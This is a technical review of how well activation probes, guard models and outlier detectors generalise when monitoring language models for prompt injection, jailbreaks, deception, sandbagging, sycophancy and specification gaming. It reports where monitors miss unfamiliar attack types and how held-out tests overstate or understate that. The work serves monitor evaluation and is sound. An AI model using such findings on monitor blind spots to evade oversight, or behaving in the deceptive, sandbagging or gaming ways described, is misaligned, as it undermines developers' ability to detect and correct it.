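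Fomin ran a language model on every prompt, recorded its activations at the last token of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression to them. Fomin first tested this linear probe with five-fold cross-validation, in which prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test data. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, Fomin trained the probe 17 times, each time leaving out one dataset and then testing on it. Fomin used this procedure to estimate performance, whereas DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out rule uses the same structure to select models.

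The class proportions in Fomin's benchmark let us calculate how well a monitor could do by recognizing datasets alone. Suppose a rule identified the source of every prompt perfectly and scored the prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that source, ignoring whether the prompt itself was harmful. With a random split, it would label about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUROC of about 0.97. With whole datasets held out, it could not score their prompts, because it would have no malicious share for those sources.

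The real probes scored even higher than this rule under cross-validation, and well below it on missing datasets:

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, whole datasets held out | Reported gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The rounded scores in the last row differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the reported gap. The Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on official test sets from six of the same sources, so testing on new prompts from the same sources is not enough to reveal the problem. The held-out AUROC ranks malicious prompts scored by one probe against safe prompts scored by another, so some of the drop may come from probes whose scores run higher or lower overall.

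Accuracy on single datasets avoids that complication. For the six sources with official test sets, Fomin compared a probe that had trained on the source with one that hadn't:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
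| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples, and the Deepset test has only 116 prompts, so its small gap is very uncertain.

The largest gap is on a dataset that is half malicious and half safe, where recognising a prompt's source would not help classify it. The probe must also have learned patterns within the dataset, such as how its malicious prompts tend to differ from its safe ones. Fomin found a weighted gap of 12.5 points across five of the six mixed datasets, leaving out one that is 95% malicious. Removing single-class datasets from a benchmark would therefore not be enough to make a random split trustworthy.

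Some of the drop also reflects lost information about real attacks. Mosscap is the only collection of password attacks among the 17 datasets, so leaving it out removes the whole category from training. A low score on Mosscap may mean that the probe had relied on the shared system prompt, or simply that it was trained without any password attacks.

To check that the sources are distinguishable, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations that the safety probe reads, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The safety probe could therefore use the source, but this doesn't prove that it does. Fomin flagged 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted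 autoencoder features as dataset shortcuts, because their weights collapsed or changed sign when a dataset was removed from the training set. Deleting all 14 changed the average AUROC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap.

Experiments that rewrite the prompts give more direct evidence of what probes rely on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a language model replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama-3.1-8B probe that had scored 99.5% on AdvBench and ordinary instructions scored only 20.6% on the rewritten AdvBench prompts, which means it flagged nearly four in five harmless prompts as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased these harmless requests to remove the AdvBench phrasing, its accuracy rose to 96.0%. The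 first rewrite is a severe test, since the probe had trained on harmful prompts with almost identical wording, but the recovery after paraphrasing is hard to explain unless the probe relied heavily on phrasing. A word-counting classifier also came close to the probes on random splits, with accuracies of 84% to 100%.

How well a probe does on a new dataset depends partly on how many datasets it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one safe and one malicious dataset. With ForbiddenQuestions as the malicious dataset, their Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 7.5% of HarmBench and 15.2% of AdvBench. Fomin's probe on the same language model, trained on 16 datasets, caught 42.8% and 90.8%. The two studies differ in other ways, including the type of classifier, but training on more datasets probably explains much of the improvement.

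A monitor can have a respectable AUROC on held-out datasets and still have poor recall at a low false positive rate. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) repeated the test on 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts. They ranked each dataset's malicious prompts against the same pool of safe ones, so they could calculate an AUROC even for datasets with no safe prompts. The Llama-3.1-8B probe's AUROC averaged about 0.90. At a 1% false positive rate, its recall averaged 31% and ranged from 4.9% on Mosscap to 77.7% on AdvBench.

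Off-the-shelf detectors are similarly uneven. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three prompt-injection detectors on one dataset, then kept those thresholds while changing the kind of attack. The share of attacks the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

### Seven attempted fixes

If probes learn the source, a natural remedy is to make the source harder for them to use. Fomin tried seven versions of this idea, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B, and tested each on held-out datasets.

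| Fix | What it does | Change, points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Penalizes features that let a second classifier name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by inverse size | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Weighting by inverse square root of size | Does the same, less strongly | −0.5 |
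| Category weighting | Balances kinds of attack instead of datasets | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and safe prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Zeroing shortcut features (Gemma) | Removes 22 autoencoder features flagged as dataset-dependent | +0.7 |

None comes close to closing gaps as large as those in the earlier tables, and the best result of seven attempts probably includes some luck. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately and doesn't rule out better settings for adversarial training.

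The most informative failure is the subspace projection, which deleted 16 directions that identify the dataset and lowered the result by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from the particular directions removed. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of emails with injected instructions, and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the outputs of an agent's tools. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing one kind of information will tend to damage the other. About 9.2% of the length of the safety probe's weight vector lies in the deleted subspace, compared with 0.4% for a random subspace of the same size.

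Changing the training data to counter a misleading cue can work better, but only if someone has noticed the cue. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a language model is being tested or used for real. The standard probes misclassified over 94% of real-use prompts written in the style of a benchmark. Probes trained on paired data, in which format and context varied independently, learned to distinguish the contexts. A developer could likewise add safe emails that resemble LLMail's attacks to the training data.

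Fomin notes that the study measures a fixed change of data, and that an attacker who searches for weaknesses may do far more damage. The results also depend on which datasets were included. If the datasets were built with shared methods, holding one out understates the drop in real use, and if they are unlike real traffic, the estimate could be too high or too low. Fomin advises choosing datasets with distinct attacks and formats and using the dataset-naming classifier as a check. About a tenth of the benchmark's prompts are exact copies of prompts in another dataset. All of these copies are safe prompts, so they may make the false positive rate on a held-out dataset look slightly too low.

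### Holding out a whole category

A probe trained without HarmBench can still learn from AdvBench what a direct harmful request looks like. In an appendix, Fomin removed whole categories from training and compared the accuracy with the results of removing one dataset at a time.

| Category | One dataset missing | Whole category missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
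| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Safe prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, and AUROC by 2.8. Fomin treats holding out datasets as a practical middle ground and points out that results vary more within categories than between them. For someone worried about unforeseen failures, though, the average matters less than the first row, where recall on direct requests dropped by 26.5 points once both AdvBench and HarmBench were held out. The two datasets lie close together in the activations, so when only one was held out, training on the other had made up for it.

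The small changes for jailbreaks and indirect injections are weak evidence that a probe can handle a new category. Jayavibhav and Qualifire also contain jailbreaks, but they belong to a separate "mixed" group, so they probably stayed in training. The three collections of indirect injections differ so much that training on some of them seems to help little with the others, and accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two were removed. The comparison is also imprecise, because Fomin's main results imply an accuracy of about 68% on indirect injections with one dataset missing, rather than 62.3%. Differences of a point or less therefore mean little.

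Developers can't tell from a failure's category how different it will look to a monitor. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements of five types: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But the same probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its correct answer to agree with the user. Training on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, gave high scores on each. The activations therefore contained a direction that covered sycophantic lies, but training on the other kinds of falsehood did not find it. A developer who tested a probe only by holding out logic would have greatly overestimated how well it would detect sycophantic lies.

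Deception probes also fail unevenly across datasets. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so again the activations contained information that the first probe didn't use.

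Guard models that read text show a similar pattern. For *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 3,010 test cases in three groups: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is judged. Each bad response has a benign counterpart for the same task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on subsets of 153,581 examples of the first two groups and kept specification gaming for testing.

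After training on insecure code, the monitor missed 0% of new insecure code examples from familiar sources, down from 59%, with 3% false alarms. Its miss rate on specification gaming in code, a failure mode it had never trained on, rose from 49% to 86%. Even the model trained on all the data missed 70%.

The repeat with an 8-billion-parameter model suggests that misses rose mostly because training made the monitor much less likely to flag any solution on this kind of task, not because it destroyed an ability to detect gaming. Before training on insecure code, that model flagged 56.7% of gaming solutions and 46.6% of benign ones, so it could already barely tell them apart. Afterwards it flagged 10.1% and 1.0%, so the gap between the two rates only fell from 10.1 to 9.1 percentage points. Because Yang and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict, their figures compare monitors at very different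 false alarm rates.

The safe data also need to be split by source. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector of attempts to extract an assistant's hidden instructions. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false positives. But they split the safe prompts at random, so a detector that had only learned what those particular safe prompts look like, and flagged everything else, could have achieved the same score. Testing on safe prompts from a new source would show whether this had happened. When Fomin removed all five safe collections from training, false positives on them rose from 5.8% to 9.5%.

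### Why the hold-out must be nested

Holding out a dataset or failure mode gives an unbiased estimate only if its score wasn't used to choose the monitor. Fomin follows this rule in one case but not in the comparison across language models. There, Fomin selected the layer and token position by accuracy on the held-out datasets, then reported AUROC on those same datasets. This probably makes the held-out scores somewhat too high and the reported gaps too small.

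For the main Llama result, Fomin instead kept a default, the final layer (layer 31) at the last token of the user's message. This gave 81.8% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for layer 27. *Latent Undertow* (2026) used the same default for 29 datasets and also found that no layer was best on all of them.

Fomin publishes scores for seven combinations of layer and token position, which allow a stricter check. For each dataset, we can choose the combination with the best accuracy on the other 16, weighted by size, and look up its accuracy on the dataset left out. For 16 of the 17 datasets, the choice is layer 27 at the last user token, which is also the best combination overall. For LLMail, the choice is layer 31 at the last token of the prompt, where the probe's accuracy on LLMail is 29.1%, compared with 84.0% for the best overall combination. This lowers the average over all datasets from 82.3%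 to about 77%.

LLMail's results had shifted the choice towards a layer that works well on LLMail. The example is fragile because one dataset accounts for the whole drop, and it is only partly nested because the probes behind the other 16 scores had all been trained on LLMail. But a developer facing an attack like LLMail for the first time would have had no reason to prefer layer 27.

Choosing a monitor separately for each dataset inflates the result even more. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes with many different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested them on ten datasets. The standard pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689. A single pair chosen on a small validation set gave 0.721, and picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing its results gave 0.797. They call the last figure an oracle ceiling and suggest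 that a developer who knows which kind of deception to expect could approach it. For unforeseen kinds of deception, 0.721 is more relevant, though the test was not fully held out because the validation samples came from three of the ten test datasets.

### The nested procedure for six failure modes

A nested hold-out is nested cross-validation with whole failure modes left out, in both the inner loop and the outer one, instead of random parts of the data. Suppose a developer has examples of six failure modes and wants to choose which of ten layers a probe should read. The procedure is as follows:

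1. Before any training, write down the six modes, the ten candidate layers and the selection rule, such as the highest average recall at a 1% false positive rate. Divide the safe data by source into parts for training, setting thresholds and testing.
2. Set aside one failure mode, say false reports of success, as the outer test.
3. Leave out one of the other five modes. Train a probe at each of the ten layers on the remaining four, set its threshold on safe data, and measure its recall on the mode left out. Repeat this for each of the five.
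4. Average the five recalls for each layer and choose the layer with the highest average.
5. Train a new probe at that layer on all five modes, set its threshold on safe data, and test it once on the false reports.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other five modes as the outer test. This gives six recalls, none of which influenced the choice of layer for the probe it measures.
7. To build the monitor for actual use, run the selection in steps 3 and 4 once more with all six modes, leaving out one at a time and training on the other five. Then train the final probe on all six at the chosen layer.

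Each outer mode takes 5 × 10 = 50 training runs in step 3 and one more in step 5, so the six outer tests take 6 × 51 = 306 runs. Step 7 adds 6 × 10 = 60 runs for selection and one for the final probe, for a total of 367. With *M* modes and *C* candidate settings, the total is *M*²*C* + *M* + 1.

Many of these runs are duplicates. A probe trained without false reports or insecure code is the same probe whichever of the two is the outer mode. There are 15 pairs of modes, so the inner loops require only 15 × 10 = 150 distinct runs. The 60 selection runs in step 7 already include every probe needed for step 5. With the final probe, the total is 211 runs, or *M*(*M*+1)*C*/2 + 1 in general. When false reports are the outer mode, for example, the developer must still choose the layer without using any recall score on false reports.

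Refitting a linear probe many times takes little compute, because the developer can compute the activations once and each fit takes minutes or less. Fine-tuning a guard model 211 times may be impractical, so the developer can try fewer settings or fix them in advance, as Fomin did with layer 31. For a language-model judge that needs no training, the hold-out affects only decisions such as the choice of prompt. Similarly, *Escalate or Close* notes that its pretrained models make the same decisions whichever attack family is missing when their thresholds are set on safe traffic alone.

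The developer must also decide which failures count as separate modes. Hidden function calls and false reports are a borderline case, since training on the first helped MOOD's guard model catch the second. If they count as two modes, one will be in training whenever the other is the outer test, so the result will measure detection of a new failure that resembles a known one. Merging them makes the test harder but leaves only five modes. Either choice is defensible if the developer makes it before seeing any scores and reports it with the results.

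The results should list each of the six outer recalls with the layer chosen for it, because an average would hide a mode that the monitor missed entirely. If the chosen layer changes from one outer mode to the next, different layers work best for different known failures, and the developer has little reason to expect the final choice to suit a seventh mode.

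## Choosing settings without any example of the failure

In step 1 of the nested procedure, the developer writes down a selection rule before any training. One such rule is to pick the candidate with the highest average recall on held-out failure modes. Other rules need fewer known failures, or none, but each replaces the missing examples with an assumption about the unforeseen failure.

| Rule | What the developer compares candidates on | Assumption |
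|---|---|---|
| Best score on familiar data | New examples from the training sources | Cues that work on known failures keep their meaning |
| Agreement across held-out domains | Known failure modes, each left out of training in turn | The next failure comes from the same population as the known ones |
| Stand-in outliers | A real dataset of unfamiliar inputs | Future outliers look to the detector much like the stand-ins |
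| Synthetic outliers | Noise, altered normal inputs, or known classes treated as unknown | The artificial novelty resembles real novelty |
| Fixed default | Nothing | A value that worked elsewhere works here |

Most of the evidence on these rules comes from image classifiers with an added outlier detector, which is meant to flag images outside the classifier's training classes.

### Best score on familiar data

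Colored MNIST is the standard case in which this rule fails, because colour predicts the label in two domains and misleads in the third. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, kept the rule but changed the validation data. They trained a network to predict an image's domain from the image and its label. The network has to learn whatever relates differently to the label across domains, which here is colour. For each validation image, they found the image with the opposite label that was closest in the network's representation, and added both to a new validation set. This pairs a red digit with one label with a red digit with the other, so colour no longer helps much in predicting the label.

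Choosing models on this balanced set raised the accuracy of plain training in the reversed domain from 10.0% to 30.7%, without using any test images. Accuracy in the other two domains fell by at most 0.4 points. On photographs of faces, where hats were a misleading cue to whether a person had a beard, accuracy in the reversed domain rose from 16.8% to 37.4%. Balancing the training data as well raised reversed-domain accuracy to 69.7% in the first case and 61.0% on faces, so better selection alone accounted for between a third and a half of the total gain.

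The correction works only for cues whose relation to the label varies between the training domains. In MOOD's training data, function calls are always safe, so there is no unsafe call to pair with a safe one. A developer therefore could not use this method to discover that function calls are an unreliable cue for safety. A stronger pretrained model doesn't remove the problem. In tests by Li and colleagues, EVA, an image model with a billion parameters, scored 98.7% on PACS and 90.7% on OfficeHome, where the domains differ mainly in style, but only 51.3% on Colored MNIST, about the same as a much smaller network.

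### Is the more accurate classifier the better detector?

Results from open-set recognition are more encouraging. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained classifiers on some of the classes in several small image datasets and used the remaining classes as unknowns. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones was 0.95. They also made a simple baseline classifier more accurate by training it longer and with better data augmentation, then flagged images as unknown when its largest raw class score was low. This improved baseline beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks.

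The figure of 0.95 pools several datasets, some of which are probably easy for both tasks and others hard for both, so the ImageNet results are more useful for comparing two classifiers trained on the same data. Vaze and colleagues tested networks from several families on 1,000 unknown categories similar to the training classes and 1,000 less similar ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar categories and 0.63 for the less similar ones. Within one family of networks, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. One vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining had included some of the supposedly unseen categories.

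Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the link between a classifier's accuracy and its ability to detect unknown classes. A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. More accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class. But this kind of calibration covers only inputs from the known classes, so it doesn't limit how confident the classifier can be about a class it has never seen.

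How well a classifier's accuracy predicts its outlier detection also depends on the detector. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark for outlier detection, reports results for seven ways of training a classifier on 200 ImageNet classes. The simple confidence score detector flags an image if the classifier's highest class probability is low. With this detector, ranking the seven classifiers by accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by AUROC on the harder outliers (rank correlation 0.96). With ASH, a detector that sets small activations to zero and simplifies the rest, the rank correlation is only 0.18, and the most accurate classifier has the lowest AUROC. Seven classifiers is a small sample, but one clear exception is enough to make accuracy an unsafe guide for an untested detector.

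Accuracy is no use for choosing the settings of a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 such detectors on the same CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy was 95.06% every time, while AUROC on the harder outliers ranged from 53.7% to 90.6%. A developer might use accuracy to choose the underlying model, but needs some other rule for the detector.

### Agreement across held-out modes

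A developer with several known failure modes can leave each out in turn, but must still decide how to combine the results. Suppose a probe at one layer catches 60% of each of three held-out modes, and a probe at another layer catches 95%, 95% and 5%. The second has the higher average, 65% to 60%, but the first has a much higher minimum. Choosing by average makes sense if the next failure is equally likely to resemble any of the three, while choosing by minimum protects against another failure like the third but lowers recall on failures like the other two.

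Neither version helps if the setting that works best on the next failure differs from the one that works best on the known failures, as happened with LLMail in Fomin's data. The rule also needs enough known modes to train on after the developer has left some out. It failed on Colored MNIST because too few remained.

### Stand-in outliers and their sources

A developer can tune an outlier detector on a real dataset that merely differs from the normal data. OpenOOD v1.5 supplies separate tuning outliers so that developers don't tune on the test outliers, and Zhang and colleagues require that no category appear in both sets. The developer picks the settings with the best AUROC on the tuning outliers and some held-back normal images, then uses those settings in the final test.

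Different categories can still come from the same source, and in OpenOOD they do:

| Normal data | Tuning outliers | Test outliers from the same source | Other test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 1,000 images in 20 categories of Tiny ImageNet | Other Tiny ImageNet images | The other CIFAR dataset, MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 or ImageNet-1K | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | Other OpenImage-O images | SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures |

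OpenOOD reports separate averages for "near" outliers, which are similar to the normal data or hard to detect, and "far" ones. Tiny ImageNet is the source of one of the two near datasets for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O is the source of one of the three far datasets for ImageNet. Settings tuned on images from these sources could depend on how the images were collected, cropped or compressed. The category rule keeps the same kinds of object from appearing in both tuning and test data, but it doesn't show how much of the score depends on the two sharing a source. A stricter version would drop the shared source from the test results, as in the three-dataset test of Shafaei and colleagues.

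*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the OpenOOD protocol, choosing settings for every method by AUROC on the supplied tuning data. Its search covers 80 combinations of settings for the new detector, 7 for ASH and 3 for ReAct, a detector that caps large activations. The new detector therefore has many more chances to fit peculiarities of the tuning outliers.

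Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several leading detectors on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD. They found that the choice of tuning dataset could change the detectors' rankings, including which one looked best.

### Treating known classes as unknown

Mondal and colleagues propose creating the tuning outliers from the classifier's own training data. With CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the method works as follows:

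1. Choose a number of classes to leave out, *M*, from 1 to 5, and pick that many classes at random.
2. Train a new classifier on the remaining classes.
3. Draw equal numbers of images from the remaining classes, as normal data, and from the omitted classes, as simulated outliers.
4. Repeat with ten random choices of omitted classes, and find the detector settings with the best average AUROC over all the classifiers and samples.
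5. Do the same for each *M*, then compare the winning settings on freshly drawn samples and keep the best.
6. Use those settings with the original classifier, which trained on all ten classes.

In symbols, with *N* retrained classifiers and *S* samples for each, steps 3 and 4 look for the settings φ that maximize

(1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*S*) Σⱼ AUROC(φ; classifier *i*, sample *j*).

Averaging over many splits keeps one unusual choice of omitted classes from determining the result. The method assumes that settings found on classifiers with fewer classes will also work for the classifier trained on all classes, and that the omitted classes resemble the outliers the detector will be used on.

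Mondal and colleagues compared this with two kinds of synthetic outlier that take less computation to make. The first is noise, with every pixel drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. The second is an adversarial image, made by slightly changing a normal image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. They tuned five detectors in all three ways and tested them on 27 combinations of classifier and outlier dataset. The counts below come from the AUROC tables.

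| Detector | Settings tuned | Omitted classes best | Noise best | Adversarial best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLF | 7 | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| VRA | 3 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| KNN | 1 | 15 | 2 | 7 |
| ReAct | 1 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| ASH | 1 | 4 | 7 | 16 |

For KNN, the two methods that need less compute tied on the remaining three combinations. According to the paper's text, the new method got all five PLF wins on ImageNet-1K with the ResNet-50 network, but the table shows three. The 27 results also reuse 11 outlier datasets, so they amount to fewer than 27 independent trials.

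Detectors with more settings gained most from tuning on omitted classes instead of noise, probably because they have more ways to fit the wrong outliers. PLF replaces each activation with a value read off a three-segment line, and its seven settings control the line's shape. Noise looks so unlike a photograph that many shapes will separate the two, so tuning on noise doesn't favor the shapes that also work on real outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, PLF's AUROC on handwritten digits was 51.8%, close to chance, when tuned on noise and 78.7% when tuned on omitted classes.

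KNN, which measures the distance from an image to its *K*-th nearest neighbour in the training data, is much harder to tune badly because *K* is its only setting. On every CIFAR test, tuning on noise and tuning on adversarial images gave AUROCs within 0.01 points of each other. Tuning on omitted classes gave the best result in all six CIFAR-10 tests, but always by less than 0.1 points. The number of settings can't be the whole explanation, since ASH also has only one and did best when tuned on adversarial images. Only two of the five detectors have more than one setting, and Mondal and Sundaramoorthi helped develop one of them, PLF.

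PLF gained more from better tuning than KNN did, but KNN was still better at detecting the near outliers for CIFAR-10. With both tuned on omitted classes, KNN had an AUROC of 90.5% and PLF 86.8%.

### Omitted classes against supplied outliers

The table compares tuning on omitted classes with a harder baseline, tuning on OpenOOD's own outliers, for the same five detectors. A positive change means that omitted classes gave the higher AUROC.

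| Normal data | Near outliers: wins | Near: average change, points | Far outliers: wins | Far: average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 4 of 10 | −0.2 | 4 of 10 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | 8 of 10 | 0.0 | 0 of 10 | −1.7 |

Mondal and colleagues call the results generally comparable. That is fair for most of the near outliers, but some losses are large. On the near outliers for CIFAR-10, PLF scored 86.75% with omitted classes and 89.74% with the supplied outliers. On the far outliers for both versions of ImageNet, PLF lost more than 3 points. The eight wins on near outliers for ImageNet were mostly tiny, and a 2.5-point loss for VRA cancelled them out.

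The ImageNet pattern suggests that outliers used for tuning help most with similar outliers. An omitted ImageNet class resembles a near outlier because it is another everyday category photographed in much the same way. The supplied tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the datasets in the far group. That shared source could explain some of the lead on far outliers, although the far group also contains two datasets from other sources.

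*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists the OpenOOD results for each test dataset separately, which allows a partial check on CIFAR-10. If the shared source helped, detectors tuned on the supplied Tiny ImageNet images should have a larger lead on the Tiny ImageNet test than on the others. KNN's lead is 0.17 points on Tiny ImageNet and between 0.13 and 0.22 on the other five datasets. With the supplied outliers, ReAct and ASH do worse on Tiny ImageNet, by about as much as on CIFAR-100. So these three detectors, each with a single setting, show no sign of an advantage from the shared source. PLF and VRA could fit the source more closely, but Mondal and colleagues report only group averages for them with the supplied outliers.

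Step 5, which chooses how many classes to omit, is a weak point in the method. Each number creates a different simulated test, so the number with the highest score may just be the one that creates the easiest test. On ImageNet-200, the main results for PLF, ASH and KNN match those for 10 omitted classes. Of the four numbers tried, 10 had the lowest average AUROC on the real outliers for PLF and ASH, and tied for lowest for KNN. The best number would have raised the average by about 0.9 points in each case.

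If a developer applies the method to a safety monitor, the closest equivalents to an image classifier's classes are kinds of ordinary conversation, such as translations, recipes and successful function calls. The developer could leave out translations, refit the outlier detector and tune it to flag them, but that would make the detector more sensitive to anything unfamiliar, including safe conversations in Swahili. Leaving out known failures instead avoids this problem, but a developer has far fewer known failures than ImageNet has classes.

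### Synthetic outliers without retraining

The main drawback of the omitted-class method is that it requires retraining. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 80 for CIFAR-100, and they note that the approach would take a lot of compute for large language models. Park and colleagues avoid retraining by altering the classifier's output. For a normal image of a dog, they delete the score for "dog" and leave the other scores unchanged, which spreads the probability over the wrong classes. They treat the altered copy as an outlier and choose the setting that best separates it from the original.

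Park and colleagues use this to tune FOLD, a detector with one setting, α. FOLD divides each image's feature vector *h* by its length raised to the power α, so α = 0 keeps the length and α = 1 removes it. The comparison below gives AUROC, in percent, averaged over all the outlier datasets. For the results labelled "fixed α" in the paper, they chose α using OpenOOD's supplied outliers rather than using a fixed default.

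| Normal data | FOLD, supplied outliers | FOLD, altered outputs | FOLD with ReAct, supplied outliers | FOLD with ReAct, altered outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.46 | 92.46 | 92.30 | 92.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.94 | 79.76 | 82.22 | 79.40 |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.65 | 88.37 | 89.07 | 89.03 |
| ImageNet-1K | 85.74 | 84.38 | 88.04 | 83.85 |

Tuning with the altered outputs lowered scores little or not at all on two datasets and by 1.4 to 4.2 points on the other two. On ImageNet-1K, FOLD combined with ReAct did worse with this tuning than ReAct alone, which scored 87.15%.

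One likely reason is that deleting a class score leaves the image's features untouched. The altered copy has the same feature vector as the original, so comparing the two gives no information about how the vectors of real outliers differ in length, the property α controls. Synthetic outliers need to vary in the property that the setting controls. For a monitor that combines a guard model with an outlier score, the synthetic inputs need to change the outlier score in a realistic way.

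Choosing by AUROC can also mean accepting more false positives at the threshold. On one of the four other networks that Park and colleagues tried, the altered outputs gave a slightly higher AUROC than the supplied outliers (85.62% versus 85.53%), but also a higher false positive rate at 95% recall (49.1% versus 45.2%).

### Choosing between detectors without labels

A developer could try to judge detectors by the pattern of their scores, without using stand-ins for the failure. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested seven strategies for choosing a detector and its settings without labels. They applied the strategies to 297 candidates, made from eight detectors with various settings, on 39 datasets. They used the labels only afterwards, to check how good the choices were.

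Three of the strategies came from earlier work on this problem and judge each candidate separately:

- The first prefers detectors whose high-scoring points are easy for a classifier to separate from the rest.
- The second prefers detectors that give most points very similar scores.
- The third splits the scores into a high group and a low group and looks for a wide gap between them.

None of the three did significantly better than picking a candidate at random, even though the third used the true number of outliers to split the scores. A wide gap shows only that a detector separates some points sharply, and those may be the wrong points. For example, a detector that gave very high scores to Swahili conversations and low scores to everything else would rate as excellent by this measure.

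The other four strategies rely on agreement between candidates. One picks the detector whose results are, on average, most similar to the others'. The assumption is that good detectors resemble each other while bad ones fail in different ways. All four strategies beat random choice, but none did significantly better than always using isolation forest, a detector that flags points that a few random splits of the data can isolate. Agreement is also a poor guide when the candidates miss the same failures. In MOOD, the 9-billion-parameter guard model and the judge of the same size both missed nearly all the false reports of success, so they would have agreed with each other.

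The developer of a safety monitor has even less information, because the data in Ma and colleagues' test already contained the outliers, only without labels. The method in Zhang, Deng and Zheng's *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) also needs outliers in the data. It predicts a detector's AUROC from how far apart the scores of normal and outlying inputs lie in an unlabelled test set, using a formula fitted to 150 labelled outlier datasets. If the test set contains no outliers, there is no second group of scores to measure. The method is also limited to predicting how one detector will do on different datasets. Zhang and colleagues leave the comparison of many detectors on one dataset to future work.

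### A fixed default

The remaining option is to use a detector with few or no settings, without tuning it. The plain confidence score has nothing to tune. Its AUROC on the near outliers for ImageNet-200 was 83.3%, higher than all five detectors in Mondal and colleagues' comparison, whether they were tuned on omitted classes or on supplied outliers. On the near outliers for CIFAR-10, it scored 88.0% and beat four of the five when they were tuned on omitted classes.

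The same default can also perform far worse than the best detector. On the far outliers for ImageNet-1K, the plain confidence score reached 85.2%, while ASH reached 95.7%. But ASH is not a safe default either. It scored 75.3% on the near outliers for CIFAR-10, almost 13 points below the plain confidence score, even after tuning on the supplied outliers. These differences between detector types are much larger than most differences between tuning rules, so a developer who tunes one detector carefully may still have chosen the wrong type.

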